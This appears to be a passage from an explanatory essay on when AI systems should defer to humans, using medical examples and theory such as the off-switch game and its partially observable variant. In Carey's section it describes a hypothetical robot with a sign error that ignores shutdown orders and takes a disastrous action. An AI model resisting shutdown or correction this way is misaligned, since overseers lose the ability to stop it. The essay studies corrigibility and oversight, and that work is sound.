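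The remedy is to record the doctor's opinion before showing the model's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order, including one in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favors combining independent judgments over giving people AI advice. It examines the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second human breaks the tie when the first human and the AI disagree. If each human is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, this rule is right 91% of the time and needs the second human in 29% of cases. The gain would be smaller if they tended to make the same mistakes.

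Recording opinions first also lets a hospital check whether overrides help. In a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if the human is right in more than half of the cases where human and model disagree. The human's overall accuracy doesn't show this, since the two may agree in most cases.

### The off-switch game

These methods assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. A separate line of theory concerns a machine that is uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

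Suppose a robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 6, because the human would allow the action only when it is good. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5. At 100%, waiting gains nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

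Real people make mistakes. Let p be the chance that the action is good, at least one half, and e the chance that the human decides wrongly. If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, call that amount G. Acting is then worth (2p − 1)G and waiting is worth (p − e)G, so waiting is better when

e < 1 − p.

A robot should defer to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure should not wait for a human who is wrong 10% of the time. This matches Mozannar and Sontag's rule, except that the robot is unsure about the human's wishes instead of a diagnosis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs.

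In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making it as unsure as possible would leave it of little use, because it would keep asking about things it could have worked out.

In the original off-switch game, the human has all the robot's information, but a doctor rarely knows everything in a model's data. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that the machine can always defer if the human has all its information, and never needs to defer if it has all the human's information.

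When the human and the machine each know something the other doesn't, the best policy can be for the machine to defer only sometimes. In one example, only the human knows which operating system a computer runs, and only the machine knows whether its code is the old or new type. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, but new code crashes it. If the machine always defers, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and defers only on new code, the average payoff is 1.75. If either side can tell the other everything it knows, the other can safely decide alone. But giving the human more information, if it is still incomplete, sometimes makes it best for the machine to defer less.

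### Carey's objection

The argument for deference assumes that the robot's beliefs about people's wishes are sound, if uncertain. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error breaks this assumption. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the program makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50.

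The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that the action is good either way. The disaster occurs in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain in the other cases. The robot can treat the outcome as uncertain and still treat its formula for valuing outcomes as certain.

Carey compares this with a robot that must obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This has a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the others, or 0.9 on average. The protection fails if the robot can avoid situations where a shutdown order works. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes making deference a separate goal that ranks above the task, so that deference no longer depends on the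 robot's doubts about what people want.

The UK liver formula wrongly predicted that cancer would lengthen a patient's survival on the waiting list. A formula like that can give a precise figure that is completely wrong for a particular patient. A hospital therefore should not use a model's own confidence to decide whether a doctor may overrule it.

### The case against deference, and the replies

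Deferring to a human takes time, and a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait long. In the off-switch game, the human's answer takes no time or effort to get. If a step is easy to reverse, the machine can take it while a human checks. For example, it can send an ambulance and call it back if the human disagrees, though the ambulance may have been needed elsewhere in the meantime.

Human forecasts are often less accurate than the machine's, and the pooled experiments suggest that giving humans control in those cases reduces accuracy. The emergency doctors' decisions about bleeding patients show that a less accurate judge can still add information, which is a reason to combine the doctor's estimate with the model's rather than replace the model's.

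Deferring to humans can also bring in their prejudices, and even a fair human doesn't guarantee a fair system. Mozannar and Sontag tested a program that flagged offensive tweets. It wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated human, the gap was 3 points. When a confidence rule divided the tweets between the program and the simulated human, the gap rose to 44.9 points. A hospital would have to check the combined decisions for each group of patients, not just the model and the doctors separately.

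Legal duties of human oversight partly address the common objection that somebody has to be accountable. But a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends provides little accountability, and a public body can be accountable for a formula without deciding each case. Patients like Sarah Meredith, who could not appeal against her liver score, most need an explanation and a way to have a mistake corrected.

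A better reason for keeping a human override is that people can catch the machine's errors. A doctor can notice that a patient has a condition missing from the model's data, like the professor's broken leg, or that a prediction makes no medical sense. The mammogram experiment shows that this protection easily fails if the doctor sees the machine's answer first. The override works best when the doctor has separate information, forms an opinion independently and has time to investigate a disagreement.

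Hospitals can also make it easier to override a machine's estimate in one direction than in the other. A nurse's worry can be enough to justify visiting a patient with a low risk score, because a visit takes little time. Before withdrawing life support, a hospital might require the doctor's prognosis to match the machine's. Such rules don't work when ventilators or livers are in short supply, because an override that gives one patient the treatment takes it away from another.

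### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some disagreements would remain even if the doctor and the model agreed on every probability. Suppose both put a man's risk of aggressive cancer at 9%, and the software recommends a biopsy only at 10% or higher. That threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A doctor who wants to do the biopsy anyway considers a missed cancer at least ten times as bad.

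Methods for combining estimates can't resolve a disagreement about how much worse one error is than another, because no biopsy result will show which ratio is right. They can even make a difference in values look like poor judgment. The emergency doctors admitted 86% of the bleeding patients, and their decisions were "correct" only 55% of the time. But that figure treats a needless admission as just as bad as sending home someone who then dies, and the doctors evidently disagreed.

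The weight a person's disagreement deserves depends on their information and track record if the dispute is about facts, and on whose decision it is if the dispute is about values. A patient can refuse a ventilator, however much it would improve the chance of survival. A patient's doctor has no similar right to decide how much a child's life should count against an adult's when both need the same organ. The off-switch game has only one human, whose wishes settle what is good. A transplant list has hundreds of people with conflicting interests, so a machine that deferred to each patient's doctor would get a different answer from each doctor.

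Mixing the two kinds of disagreement also makes the forecasts less accurate. A doctor who thinks a patient deserves priority, but can get it only by reporting a higher risk, has a reason to say 70% when they believe 50%. If many doctors do this, their estimates become miscalibrated, and the formula for combining odds carries the error into every patient's estimate. A hospital can reduce this incentive by asking for the probability and the case for an exception separately, and by having different people decide on the exception.
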